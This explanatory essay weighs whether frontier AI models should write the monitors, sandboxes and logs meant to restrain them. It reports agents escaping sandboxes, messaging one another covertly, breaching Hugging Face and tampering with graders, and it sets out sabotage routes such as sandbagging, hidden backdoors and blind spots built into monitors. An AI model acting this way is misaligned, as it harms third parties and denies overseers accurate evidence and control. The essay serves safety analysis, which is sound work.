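# Trusted and untrusted AI coding assistants in building AI control infrastructure

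## What is being built, and what makes an AI assistant trusted or untrusted

AI control infrastructure is the software that monitors, confines, logs or stops AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. Its builders want it to work even if an agent is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Building it is mostly ordinary programming, and models now do a large part of the programming at the leading AI companies. A developer therefore has to decide how much of the control code to let the models it wants to restrain write. It can let frontier models (the most capable models it has at the time) write the code and have people review it. It can keep the work to people and weaker models that it has grounds to trust. Or it can let frontier models write only some of the components.

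### One job: getting an alert to a person

One piece of AI control infrastructure is the service that collects AI agents' suspicious actions and shows the worst of them to a human. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published figures on the scale of this work in September 2026. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reported for Business Standard that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and a second system reads the record afterwards. The second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, go to humans. Whoever writes the code that selects those 50 has a large say in what Anthropic's staff learn about their agents.

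A human engineer could write the alert service over some weeks. A weaker model could perhaps write it under close direction, with more mistakes. A frontier model would probably finish first, but it may well be the same model as the agents whose alerts the service has to carry.

The alert service is one of six parts that make up most control infrastructure. Each can fail silently, meaning it stops doing its job while everything a person would normally look at stays the same.

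| Part | What it does | What a silent failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | A program, often itself a model, that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and raises alerts | It rates one class of harmful action as harmless, and the daily number of alerts hardly changes |
| Sandbox | An isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach | One route to the outside stays open, and nothing happens until an agent uses it |
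| Log store | Keeps the record of what each agent did | Some entries go missing, and an investigator later reads a record that looks complete |
| Alert routing | Ranks alerts and carries them to someone who can act | A serious alert lands below the cut-off, and the queue looks as busy as ever |
| Permission system | Decides which agent may use which tool, password or dataset | An agent holds wider rights than the policy allows, and every legitimate request still succeeds |
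| Shutdown control | Stops one agent or all of them | The control panel shows that everything has stopped while some processes go on running |

Unlike most software, control infrastructure mostly lacks users who complain when it breaks, because a broken monitor and well-behaved agents both result in few or no alerts. According to the same account, Anthropic's online monitor blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions in August. If a flaw had halved that rate, everyone might have taken the lower number as good news.

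The flaw could be an honest mistake or sabotage, which is deliberate damage to the work or its safeguards. One form of sabotage is a backdoor, a flaw the author deliberately hides in the code for later use. The finished code may look the same in all these cases, but they differ in how likely another flaw is and whether its author tried to place it where nobody would look.

### What the labels mean

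An untrusted model is one whose developer cannot rule out that it would deliberately undermine safeguards and hide having done so. A trusted model is one the developer judges unlikely to do this, usually because it has too little covert capability, which is the ability to plan and carry out harmful acts without leaving signs that overseers would notice. It is hard for a developer to establish that a model is too weak in this respect.

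The labels "trusted" and "untrusted" describe the developer's evidence about a model, so a model can behave perfectly well and still be untrusted. Suppose a frontier model has submitted a thousand pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase, which someone reviews before merging them) and all of them were clean. An honest model would leave much the same record as a model that meant harm but was waiting for a more important change that it expected nobody to read closely. The record is useful evidence of competence, but it gives the developer little evidence about which of these models it has.

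A trusted model need not be competent or even well-intentioned. A weak model that writes bad code can be trusted in this sense because its errors are real mistakes and it lacks the skill to disguise anything worse. The label can also change. A developer might withdraw it after finding that a model can hide more than anyone had thought, or might one day extend it to a strong model if better evidence about that model's aims became available. The most capable models are usually untrusted at present, but the label depends on what the developer knows about a model rather than on whether it is a frontier model.

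In a control evaluation, a common test, the developer tells a model to act against the safeguards and checks whether they hold. If they do, that is evidence that the safeguards can withstand that model. It does not make the model trusted, because the test does not show what the model would do without the instruction.

### Author, reviewer, monitor

In this work, a model can be an author, a reviewer or a running monitor, and arguments about "using AI for safeguards" often conflate these roles. An author writes the code. A reviewer reads a proposed change and comments on it before the merge. A running monitor is part of the finished system and judges agents' behaviour while they work.

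Anthropic uses Claude for at least two of these. Claude writes most of the company's code, and, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Most of those bugs were presumably honest mistakes, so the figure is a poor guide to how well the reviewer would catch problems that an author was trying to hide.

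The monitor's job has its own research literature. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has had one model review another's actions and flag any pursuit of a task other than the assigned one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that the relative strength of the two models affected how accurately the reviewer caught this. That finding is relevant to choosing which model should serve as the monitor, but the main subject here is who should write the system.

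A wrong line that an AI coding assistant writes in the permission system affects every request until someone finds it, whereas a wrong judgement by a monitor affects one action. But people can read the assistant's pull request at leisure, run it and send it back, which they can't do with a decision that a monitor has to make in seconds.

The jobs also depend on one another. Suppose a developer picks a trusted model as the monitor, and an untrusted model writes the code that delivers the monitor's alerts. Even if the monitor raises every alert it should, the alerts may not arrive if the untrusted model's code is faulty and no one checked it well enough to notice.

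### How much of the code models already write

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, by the company's count. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. The count covers lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly cited figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The company considers the lower figure conservative because its attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from automatic generators rather than people.

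The share of code written by AI has recently grown fast, and Anthropic is not typical. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson put the company's share at between 70% and 90%, with Claude Code writing about 90% of its own code. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that the figure at his company was about 30%, but that figure is now old.

A second measure is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The term comes from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. "Leads" is AL4, and means that the model can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision, in Anthropic's wording as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts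 building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026). At this level the human mainly reviews and approves, according to Scripps News. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. At AL3 the model does large chunks of the work under close direction. Anthropic derived these shares from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

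Both measures are self-reported. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* pointed out that nobody had audited the code figures and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public. More broadly, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

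In the one outside investigation since then, which lasted 11 weeks, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. This makes Anthropic's own numbers harder to dismiss as salesmanship. But METR measured the pace of progress, not who wrote which lines of code, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

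These figures, including the 26%, do not separate safety code from other code, which is a larger problem for working out who writes safeguards. A line in a billing page counts the same as a line in the permission system. If control infrastructure makes up less than a fifth of the code Anthropic merges, which seems likely, Claude could have written all of it or none of it and still have an overall share of 80%.

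The closest available breakdown is by computing power. Raj reported that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power for the AI-driven part. Scripps News called this "safety monitoring", which is narrower than the "safety work" in other accounts. Taken at face value, AI-driven research devotes a larger share of its computing power to safety than Anthropic's research as a whole. But safety work includes experiments that never become part of any monitor or sandbox, and Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of attention to safety.

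### Calendar time and headcount

For a developer worried about all this, hiring more engineers would shorten a project only where the work can be divided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the alert service would take one engineer ten weeks. Two of those weeks go to connectors for separate tools, which ten people could write in parallel. Four go to steps that each depend on the one before: the alert format, then the database, then the ranking, then the screen where a person reads the result. For the last four weeks, the new service runs alongside the old one while the team waits for enough real alerts to set its thresholds.

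Ten engineers bring the ten weeks down to 8.2, because only the connectors go faster (and this ignores the time that newcomers need to learn the codebase). An AI author that writes ten times as fast as the one engineer shortens the connectors and the chain alike. Six weeks of writing become 0.6, and the whole job takes 4.6. In symbols, with *D* weeks of divisible writing, *S* of sequential writing and *W* of waiting:

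- *n* engineers need *D*/*n* + *S* + *W* weeks;
- one author who is *k* times as fast needs (*D* + *S*)/*k* + *W* weeks.

Both totals include the waiting time, which neither human nor AI authors can shorten. They should also include review time. If people need two extra weeks to read what the AI wrote, its total rises from 4.6 to 6.6 weeks, and more than half of the advantage over ten engineers is lost. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, the general principle that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, and reports that human code review has already become a new bottleneck at the company.

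A few weeks matter most to a developer that has paused work until its safeguards are ready. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will continue if progress on safety is not good enough by January. The stated aims are better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), not control infrastructure as such, but the incentive to finish the safeguards quickly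 is the same. With the invented numbers above, ten engineers would overrun a six-week delay by more than two weeks, while the AI author would finish within it if review stayed short.

Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the announcement. As a security measure, the company is also replacing outside software with its own where it can, and Amodei said Claude had sped this up. Claude is therefore helping to build software for security reasons, though that software does not necessarily include anything that restrains Claude.

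The same announcement contained a rule that bears more directly on the choice of author. For 14 days after a new frontier model finishes training, Anthropic will not use it for research that would make the next generation more capable, which gives human researchers time to study it. Security and safety research is exempt, provided the company has cleared the model for internal use. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, complains that the company itself decides which research belongs in each category. The exemption is also awkward for safeguards, because a new model may work on them during the two weeks when its developer knows least about it.

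## The case for letting frontier models write safeguards under review

AI agents are already running without adequate safeguards, and this has done harm. The argument for using frontier models is that they can write the missing safeguards sooner than people or weaker models can. Current models are unlikely to be capable saboteurs, and if one did plant a flaw, its code would still have to pass the same review as other code. On this view, a developer that keeps its best models away from the work prolongs a known danger by some weeks to avoid a more speculative one.

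The argument doesn't need the model to be trusted. It needs only a chance of sabotage low enough to be worth taking.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to test the models' full capabilities, and it relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got out through a software package service that the sandboxes could reach. They also used the service to leave one another messages, and they searched for solutions to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff found out only after an alert on 19 July about odd activity on the company's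 own network led them to the agents. They connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works. They covered many of the frontier training runs and most of the internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. The evaluations also lacked the protections that OpenAI puts around its models when customers use them. OpenAI later tested the models with its ordinary ChatGPT set-up in place and found that this could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

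In October OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring system on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI as saying this would have given staff time to step in "well before our models were able to access external services".

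The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent check of it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* pointed out. It may also overstate how well the system performs, because OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitoring better at spotting this kind of behaviour. A live case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. According to Business Today, the monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

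So the missing monitoring probably did matter, but it is less clear that faster programming would have supplied it. OpenAI already had a working monitor and was using it on the workloads it considered most dangerous. If it left out the evaluations to save computing power, or because nobody thought of them, faster programming would have changed nothing. OpenAI has not said why it left them out.

An alert also needs someone to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. OpenAI's technical report says that staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Another team had noticed similar activity in late May. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models,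 was evaluating an OpenAI model when its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. By OpenAI's account, the institute stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

The incident gives more support to faster coding where the software did not yet exist. At the end of August, OpenAI was still developing shutdown controls, which were tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task, and a mechanism to end an evaluation when the people paged did not respond.

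### Why weeks mattered in 2026

In response, OpenAI soon began delaying research to strengthen its safeguards. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). After the September escape, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, for 11 days.

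On 28 September OpenAI went further and proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star", so it is some way from a working rule. Still, the guidelines imply a good deal of programming. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts, live monitoring, and an alert that pages someone and can pause a run by itself. If a run can't go ahead without these safeguards, each extra week spent writing them may delay it by a week.

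Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after finding that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. During the pause, it built a classifier to catch models trying to escape. Most of the training then resumed, but some environments had to wait for human review or a better version of the classifier.

Anthropic began moving staff to security work in early April, before the July disclosures, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). About 150 product engineers went to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

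A company that interrupts most of its product development to get security work done clearly lacks some resource that frontier models might help supply. But Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code by May, and the company still needed the 150 engineers. Perhaps they were mostly directing Claude, or perhaps much of the work was deciding which accounts to close and which old services to retire, where writing code was never the slow part. Anthropic didn't report in its post how the time was divided, and the number of weeks that faster coding would save depends heavily on that.

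OpenAI is more confident and expects models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". It has used its own models to search its critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) reported the company's finding that experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August and that agents were also taking over much of the troubleshooting. This finding is about research activity and doesn't measure how much time a frontier model saves on a safeguard after people have checked the result.

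### Would a current model sabotage its own safeguards?

To sabotage a safeguard, a model needs the ability to act covertly as well as bad intentions, and the flaw it plants has to pass review and last until it is useful. Proponents can point out that anyone reading the reasoning of the agents in the Hugging Face incident could see them misbehaving. Some tried to fool the software that graded their test by erasing or tampering with their own outputs, and OpenAI found them "highly explicit" about these attempts in their chains of thought. None of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders or monitors see, and there was little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

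As far as anyone can tell, the agents' goal was to pass a test. A model with that goal has no obvious reason to use a programming task to plant a backdoor for later use, and if it did, a monitor might well detect the plan in its reasoning.

OpenAI could only count the deception it found, so a model that hid its reasoning well would be missing from the sample. Direct tests of covert capability are therefore better evidence than incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had slowed training because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

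A model fixated on passing tests could also write poor safeguards without intending sabotage. If it were given tests for a monitor it had to write, it might produce a monitor that passes them but doesn't work. The result could be about as bad as sabotage, though the flaw should be easier to find because the model would not have chosen it to be hard to notice.

### What review adds

Anthropic's automated reviewer covers infrastructure code too, and OpenAI also tests the finished system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape its sandboxes, reach the live internet or contact agents they should not be able to contact. РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safeguards and found several weaknesses. Such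 testing can find a weakness even if no one knows who introduced it or why.

Review can also cover the decision to rely on a safeguard. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, someone outside the group that wrote a safety case writes a dissent looking for flaws in it, and every senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run.

Safeguards written by humans need review too. OpenAI's technical report says that accidental security gaps often come from human error, or from several small changes that combine badly over days or weeks. Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. Proponents are therefore right to insist that AI-written code with some flaws be compared with human-written code that has some flaws too.

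But a review process doesn't always work. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its automated monitors' correct flags of faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Nobody had deliberately disguised those faults, and reviewers would find it harder to catch a flaw that its author had tried to hide.

### A break-even calculation

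How unlikely does sabotage have to be before the faster author is the better choice? A simple model helps. All the numbers in it are invented. It uses five quantities:

- *h* is the weekly hazard without the safeguard, meaning the harm the developer should expect in an average week;
- *d* is the number of weeks of delay if a slower author writes the safeguard;
- *p* is the chance that the frontier model leaves a hidden defect that gets past review;
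- *k* is how far the defect raises the hazard, as a multiple of *h*;
- *T* is the number of weeks until someone finds the defect.

Waiting for the slower author results in harm of *h* × *d*. Using the frontier model results in expected harm from sabotage of *p* × *k* × *h* × *T*. The frontier model is the better choice when *p* < *d*/(*k* × *T*).

Suppose the slower author takes four extra weeks and a hidden defect would last 40 weeks. If the defect leaves the developer as exposed as it was with no safeguard, *k* is 1 and the break-even chance is 4/40, or 10%. Many people would accept that the real chance is lower. If the defect is five times as bad as having no safeguard, *k* is 5 and the break-even chance falls to 2%.

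*k* could easily be above 1, because a company that believes its monitor works will run more agents and give them wider permissions. It could be far above 1 if the flaw is a backdoor, since a saboteur can wait until using it would do the most damage. The table keeps the delay at four weeks and shows the break-even chance for other values of *k*.

| How far the defect raises the hazard (*k*) | Found after 8 weeks | Found after 40 weeks |
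|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The eight-week column loosely matches a real case. In the Hugging Face case, agents first gained forbidden internet access through the package service on 26 May, and OpenAI began to shut the evaluations down nearly eight weeks later, on 19 July. However, those agents were not hiding a defect in a safeguard, and an agent that was might go undetected for much longer.

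Review lowers *p* and probably *T*, which strengthens the case for using the frontier model, but it also takes time. If checking the model's code takes two of the four weeks saved, every figure in the table halves.

Nobody has measured *p*, *k* or *T* for control infrastructure. A developer could measure *d* by giving the same component to two teams, but the four weeks used here is invented, like all the other values. There is no good figure for *h* either. Fortune (2026) reported the closest one, an estimate by outside experts that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the hack. That estimate leaves out any harm to Hugging Face. But *h* cancels out, at least while the developer keeps its agents running.

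The model also leaves out the slower author's own mistakes. If a human engineer would leave an equally bad and well-hidden flaw 3% of the time, the value to compare with the table is the frontier model's *p* minus 3 percentage points.

### Why not stay paused?

A developer could avoid the dilemma by stopping the dangerous work until people had written the safeguards, however long that took. In the model, *h* would be zero during the wait, so delay would cause no harm and even a tiny chance of sabotage would be too much. This is probably the best reply to the argument from urgency, since the urgency comes largely from the developer's decision to continue that work.

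But pausing also causes losses. Let *c* be the loss from each week of pause, in the same units as *h*. The break-even chance becomes (*c* × *d*)/(*k* × *h* × *T*). If that loss is half the expected harm from a week of unprotected running, the 10% above becomes 5% and the 2% becomes 1%. The hazard no longer cancels, so the developer has to compare its lost research and lost ground to competitors with the expected harm to everyone else. Companies and outsiders may well disagree about that comparison.

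OpenAI has said that pausing training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, and has argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A partial pause is less of a disadvantage, but it leaves some of the hazard in place. During its August pause, OpenAI continued with smaller training runs and evaluations, and with its products. A pause that stopped every frontier agent would also stop the agents that could write safeguards quickly.

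Even so, OpenAI argues that some delay is worth it. In November it wrote that its new requirements slow releases but "give us greater confidence to safely move forward", and by then it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic has also delayed its next training run, and says the world would benefit from "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. If such a mechanism made rivals wait too, *c* would fall, and more developers could accept having the slower author write their safeguards.

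Mowshowitz doubts that faster safeguards help much. In thezvi, he rejects monitoring models and catching their escape attempts as a medium- or long-term solution, and warns that a developer that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". He would accept repeated testing that uncovers the underlying problem. If he is right, a developer gains more from a pause by finding out why its models misbehave than by finishing the next monitor.

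## The case for keeping safeguards to people and trusted models

The stricter policy is to let only people and trusted models write control infrastructure, and accept that the work will take longer. Its supporters argue that a misaligned model would have more reason to sabotage its own monitor than any other software, and that a sabotaged monitor would hide whatever went wrong afterwards. The developer would also lose its evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Supporters can make this argument without claiming that current frontier models are plotting anything.

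### An author with a stake in the result

Companies don't let accountants audit their own books, because the audit is where any theft would come out, and accountants don't take this as an accusation. A frontier model that writes the monitor for its own copies is in a similar position. If the model is aligned, the developer loses only time by giving the job to someone else, but if it is misaligned, a monitor that missed its actions would make almost anything it tried later easier.

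Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, gives an example of a model with persistent dangerous goals, one that routinely checks whether an important task offers a chance to disable its monitoring. Anthropic thinks Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have such goals. But the company was using it for work that included security and deployment safeguards, and some of its uses had no human operator.

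A model can have this conflict of interest without a long-term plan. If its only goal is to have its tasks count as successes, it would still gain from a monitor that ignores cheating. Some of OpenAI's agents had much the same goal when they tried to fool their grader.

A weaker model might have the same stake, but it probably couldn't exploit the opportunity unnoticed. Most human engineers don't have that stake because the monitor doesn't watch them, although they do want to finish on time.

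### What a broken monitor hides

A flaw in a monitor can hide every later incident of the kind the monitor misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions in each of ten equally common classes, and then a flaw makes it miss everything in one class. The overall catch rate falls to 81%, and the developer could easily overlook the drop because it doesn't know how many harmful actions there were. An honest mistake may do no more damage than that, but if the author planted the flaw for later models to find, those models could limit their harmful actions to that class, and the catch rate would fall to zero.

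An accidental gap in one of Anthropic's searches went unnoticed for weeks and hid an incident that was already months old. In July 2026, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR. The missing set contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

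Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. It could repeat the search only because it still had the transcripts, so a developer should probably worry about who writes the code that stores its logs at least as much as who writes its monitor.

A compromised monitor also makes a lack of alerts uninformative. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its agents are doing serious harm. A working monitor would miss that harm altogether one time in ten and would never raise a false alarm. After three months without an alert, the developer should lower its estimate to about 1%. If the monitor is compromised and would have raised no alert whether or not there was harm, the estimate should stay at 10%.

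In practice, the developer won't know whether its monitor is compromised. If it puts the chance at 20%, regardless of whether the agents are harmful, the quiet three months should lower its estimate of the chance that the agents are harmful to about 3%. But the two risks are correlated when the model running the agents also wrote the monitor, because a harmful model is more likely to have compromised it. If the monitor is compromised in half the cases where the agents are harmful, and in none of the others, the estimate should be nearly 6%.

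Safety assessments do rely on periods without known incidents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March, agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but added that METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody at METR or Anthropic then knew about the January case. It happened in an evaluation, not in public use, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement, but METR would surely have wanted to know about it.

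Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's August assessment. Anthropic's argument relies on the company noticing if its models misbehave badly, but Mowshowitz points out that it did not notice the first three cases until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

### Two safeguards with one author

The usual protection against a broken safeguard is a second safeguard. If two safeguards each miss 10% of incidents and their misses are independent, only 1% of incidents will get past both. But if one author gave both the same blind spot, they may miss the same incidents, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and up to 10% can get past both.

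Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. If *q* is the share of incidents that each safeguard misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*q*² + *r* × *q* × (1 − *q*).

| Correlation between the misses (*r*) | Incidents that both safeguards miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a slight correlation between the safeguards' failures nearly doubles the number of incidents that get through. A third safeguard would cut the number to one in 1,000 if all three failed independently, but the worst case would stay at 100 if its author gave it the same blind spot as the others.

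This can happen without malice, and with a human author too. But a company can have different engineers write the monitor and the sandbox, whereas using two copies of one model is more like having the same engineer write both. Since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, it has probably written parts of several safeguards that are supposed to back one another up.

The problem also affects checks done by AI models. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 score the environments used to train Opus 4.6, looking for any that might reward power-seeking. It also tested whether Opus 4.6, acting as a monitor, would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and relied largely on Opus 4.5 to grade the results. An older Claude may be easier to trust than a newer one, but it could still have the same blind spots. A developer that wants independent safeguards therefore needs authors that are both trusted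 and unlikely to share the untrusted model's blind spots.

### Thompson's lecture and the tools underneath

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, raised a related problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Computers usually run the output of a compiler, which translates the source code people read into machine instructions. Thompson concluded that reading source code cannot establish trust in a program if the tools that built it are untrusted. He suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more.

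This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a frontier model's safeguards trustworthy by having people read them. It also complicates the stricter policy. If Claude has written most of a company's recent code, some of that code may well be in the tools that build and test everything else. An engineer could write every line of a monitor by hand and then build it with a tool that an untrusted model had changed. To be consistent, a developer would have to keep frontier models away from the build tools as well, or find another defence against compromised tools.

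### The sabotage pathways in Anthropic's risk reports

In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) described nine pathways by which a model's sabotage could lead to catastrophe. The 2026 reports list eight, three of which bear directly on who should write safeguards.

In diffuse sandbagging, a model deliberately underperforms across a large amount of safety research. It might write buggy code, take too long over experiments or draw false conclusions, and no single failure would look worse than an ordinary mistake. Targeted sabotage is a few well-chosen actions, such as putting a very damaging bug into an important system or tampering with a handful of experiments. Code backdoors are flaws that later models could find easily but people could not, and they would make the company's systems much easier to compromise.

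The table gives Anthropic's ratings for Opus 4.6 and METR's view of Anthropic's conclusion that each pathway adds little risk. "Strong", "moderate" and "weak" describe how much each factor reassures Anthropic.

| Pathway | Harmful actions required | Model probably not inclined to do it | Monitoring and related safeguards | METR, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Many, each simple | Strong | Weak | Mostly agrees |
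| Targeted sabotage | Few, each complex | Moderate | Moderate | Agrees |
| Code backdoors | Few, each complex | Moderate | Moderate | Agrees |

Anthropic is also moderately reassured about backdoors by standard security measures, such as limits on network traffic. It notes that security-relevant code is reviewed much more consistently than early research code. It saw no sabotage when it gave Opus 4.6 tempting opportunities in mock high-stakes coding work. In other simulations, however, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found frontier agents covertly changing code.

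The ratings for monitoring hold only if the monitoring works. If the model under assessment helped write the monitor, the developer can't count it as a separate source of reassurance, because the same bad intentions could lead the model both to commit sabotage and to write a monitor that misses it. The developer's case would then depend more on the model's good intentions, which are the hardest part to establish.

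Anthropic reasonably answers that it doesn't need to catch every attempt. Catching even a low percentage would probably be enough, because the company would then search for the others. If each attempt has a 10% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one of 20 is 88%. But a saboteur with access to the right component may need only one attempt, which would have a 90% chance of going unnoticed. In the pilot report, Anthropic was less reassured about harm from one-off actions than about harm from plans that need long and reliable execution. The 88% figure also assumes that the chances of detecting each attempt are independent. If all 20 attempts fall within the same blind spot, the monitor will catch none of them.

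The time lost to diffuse sandbagging is a weaker argument for the stricter policy. Anthropic estimated that sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. In the alert-service example, an AI author working at a quarter of its normal speed would finish in 6.4 weeks instead of 4.6, while ten engineers would take 8.2. Bad code and false conclusions would do more harm than the delay.

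The risk also depends heavily on how the company uses the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) called serious harm from sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight. It considered such harm very unlikely if models could not do complex work reliably and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. Anthropic argued at the time that people were still often involved in every critical area of research, but it expected this to change. By Anthropic's measure, Claude now "leads" much more of the research than it did then. Probably the most practical argument for the stricter policy is that a developer can decide which jobs to give a model, even though it can't easily find out the model's goals.

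### What METR accepted and disputed

METR has repeatedly accepted that the risk is low while disputing some of the reasons. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that each of the nine original pathways added little risk. The main objection was that Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which is simple enough for the model to do without writing it down. Anthropic may therefore have been overconfident about its monitoring, which partly relied on reading what the model wrote. METR still thought such hidden reasoning was unlikely.

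Anthropic conceded a similar point about sandbagging in its report on Opus 4.6. If the opportunity to underperform is obvious, a model might take it without reasoning about it, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would find no sign of it.

By March 2026 the disagreement was sharper. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from its assessment, while METR gave its own position as "uncertain". METR thought the model could probably recognise some of the test scenarios as artificial, which would make its good behaviour in them weaker evidence. It also found little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities, since Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees. The evidence on whether the model could disguise its reasoning was gathered without extra training that might have brought out more of that ability.

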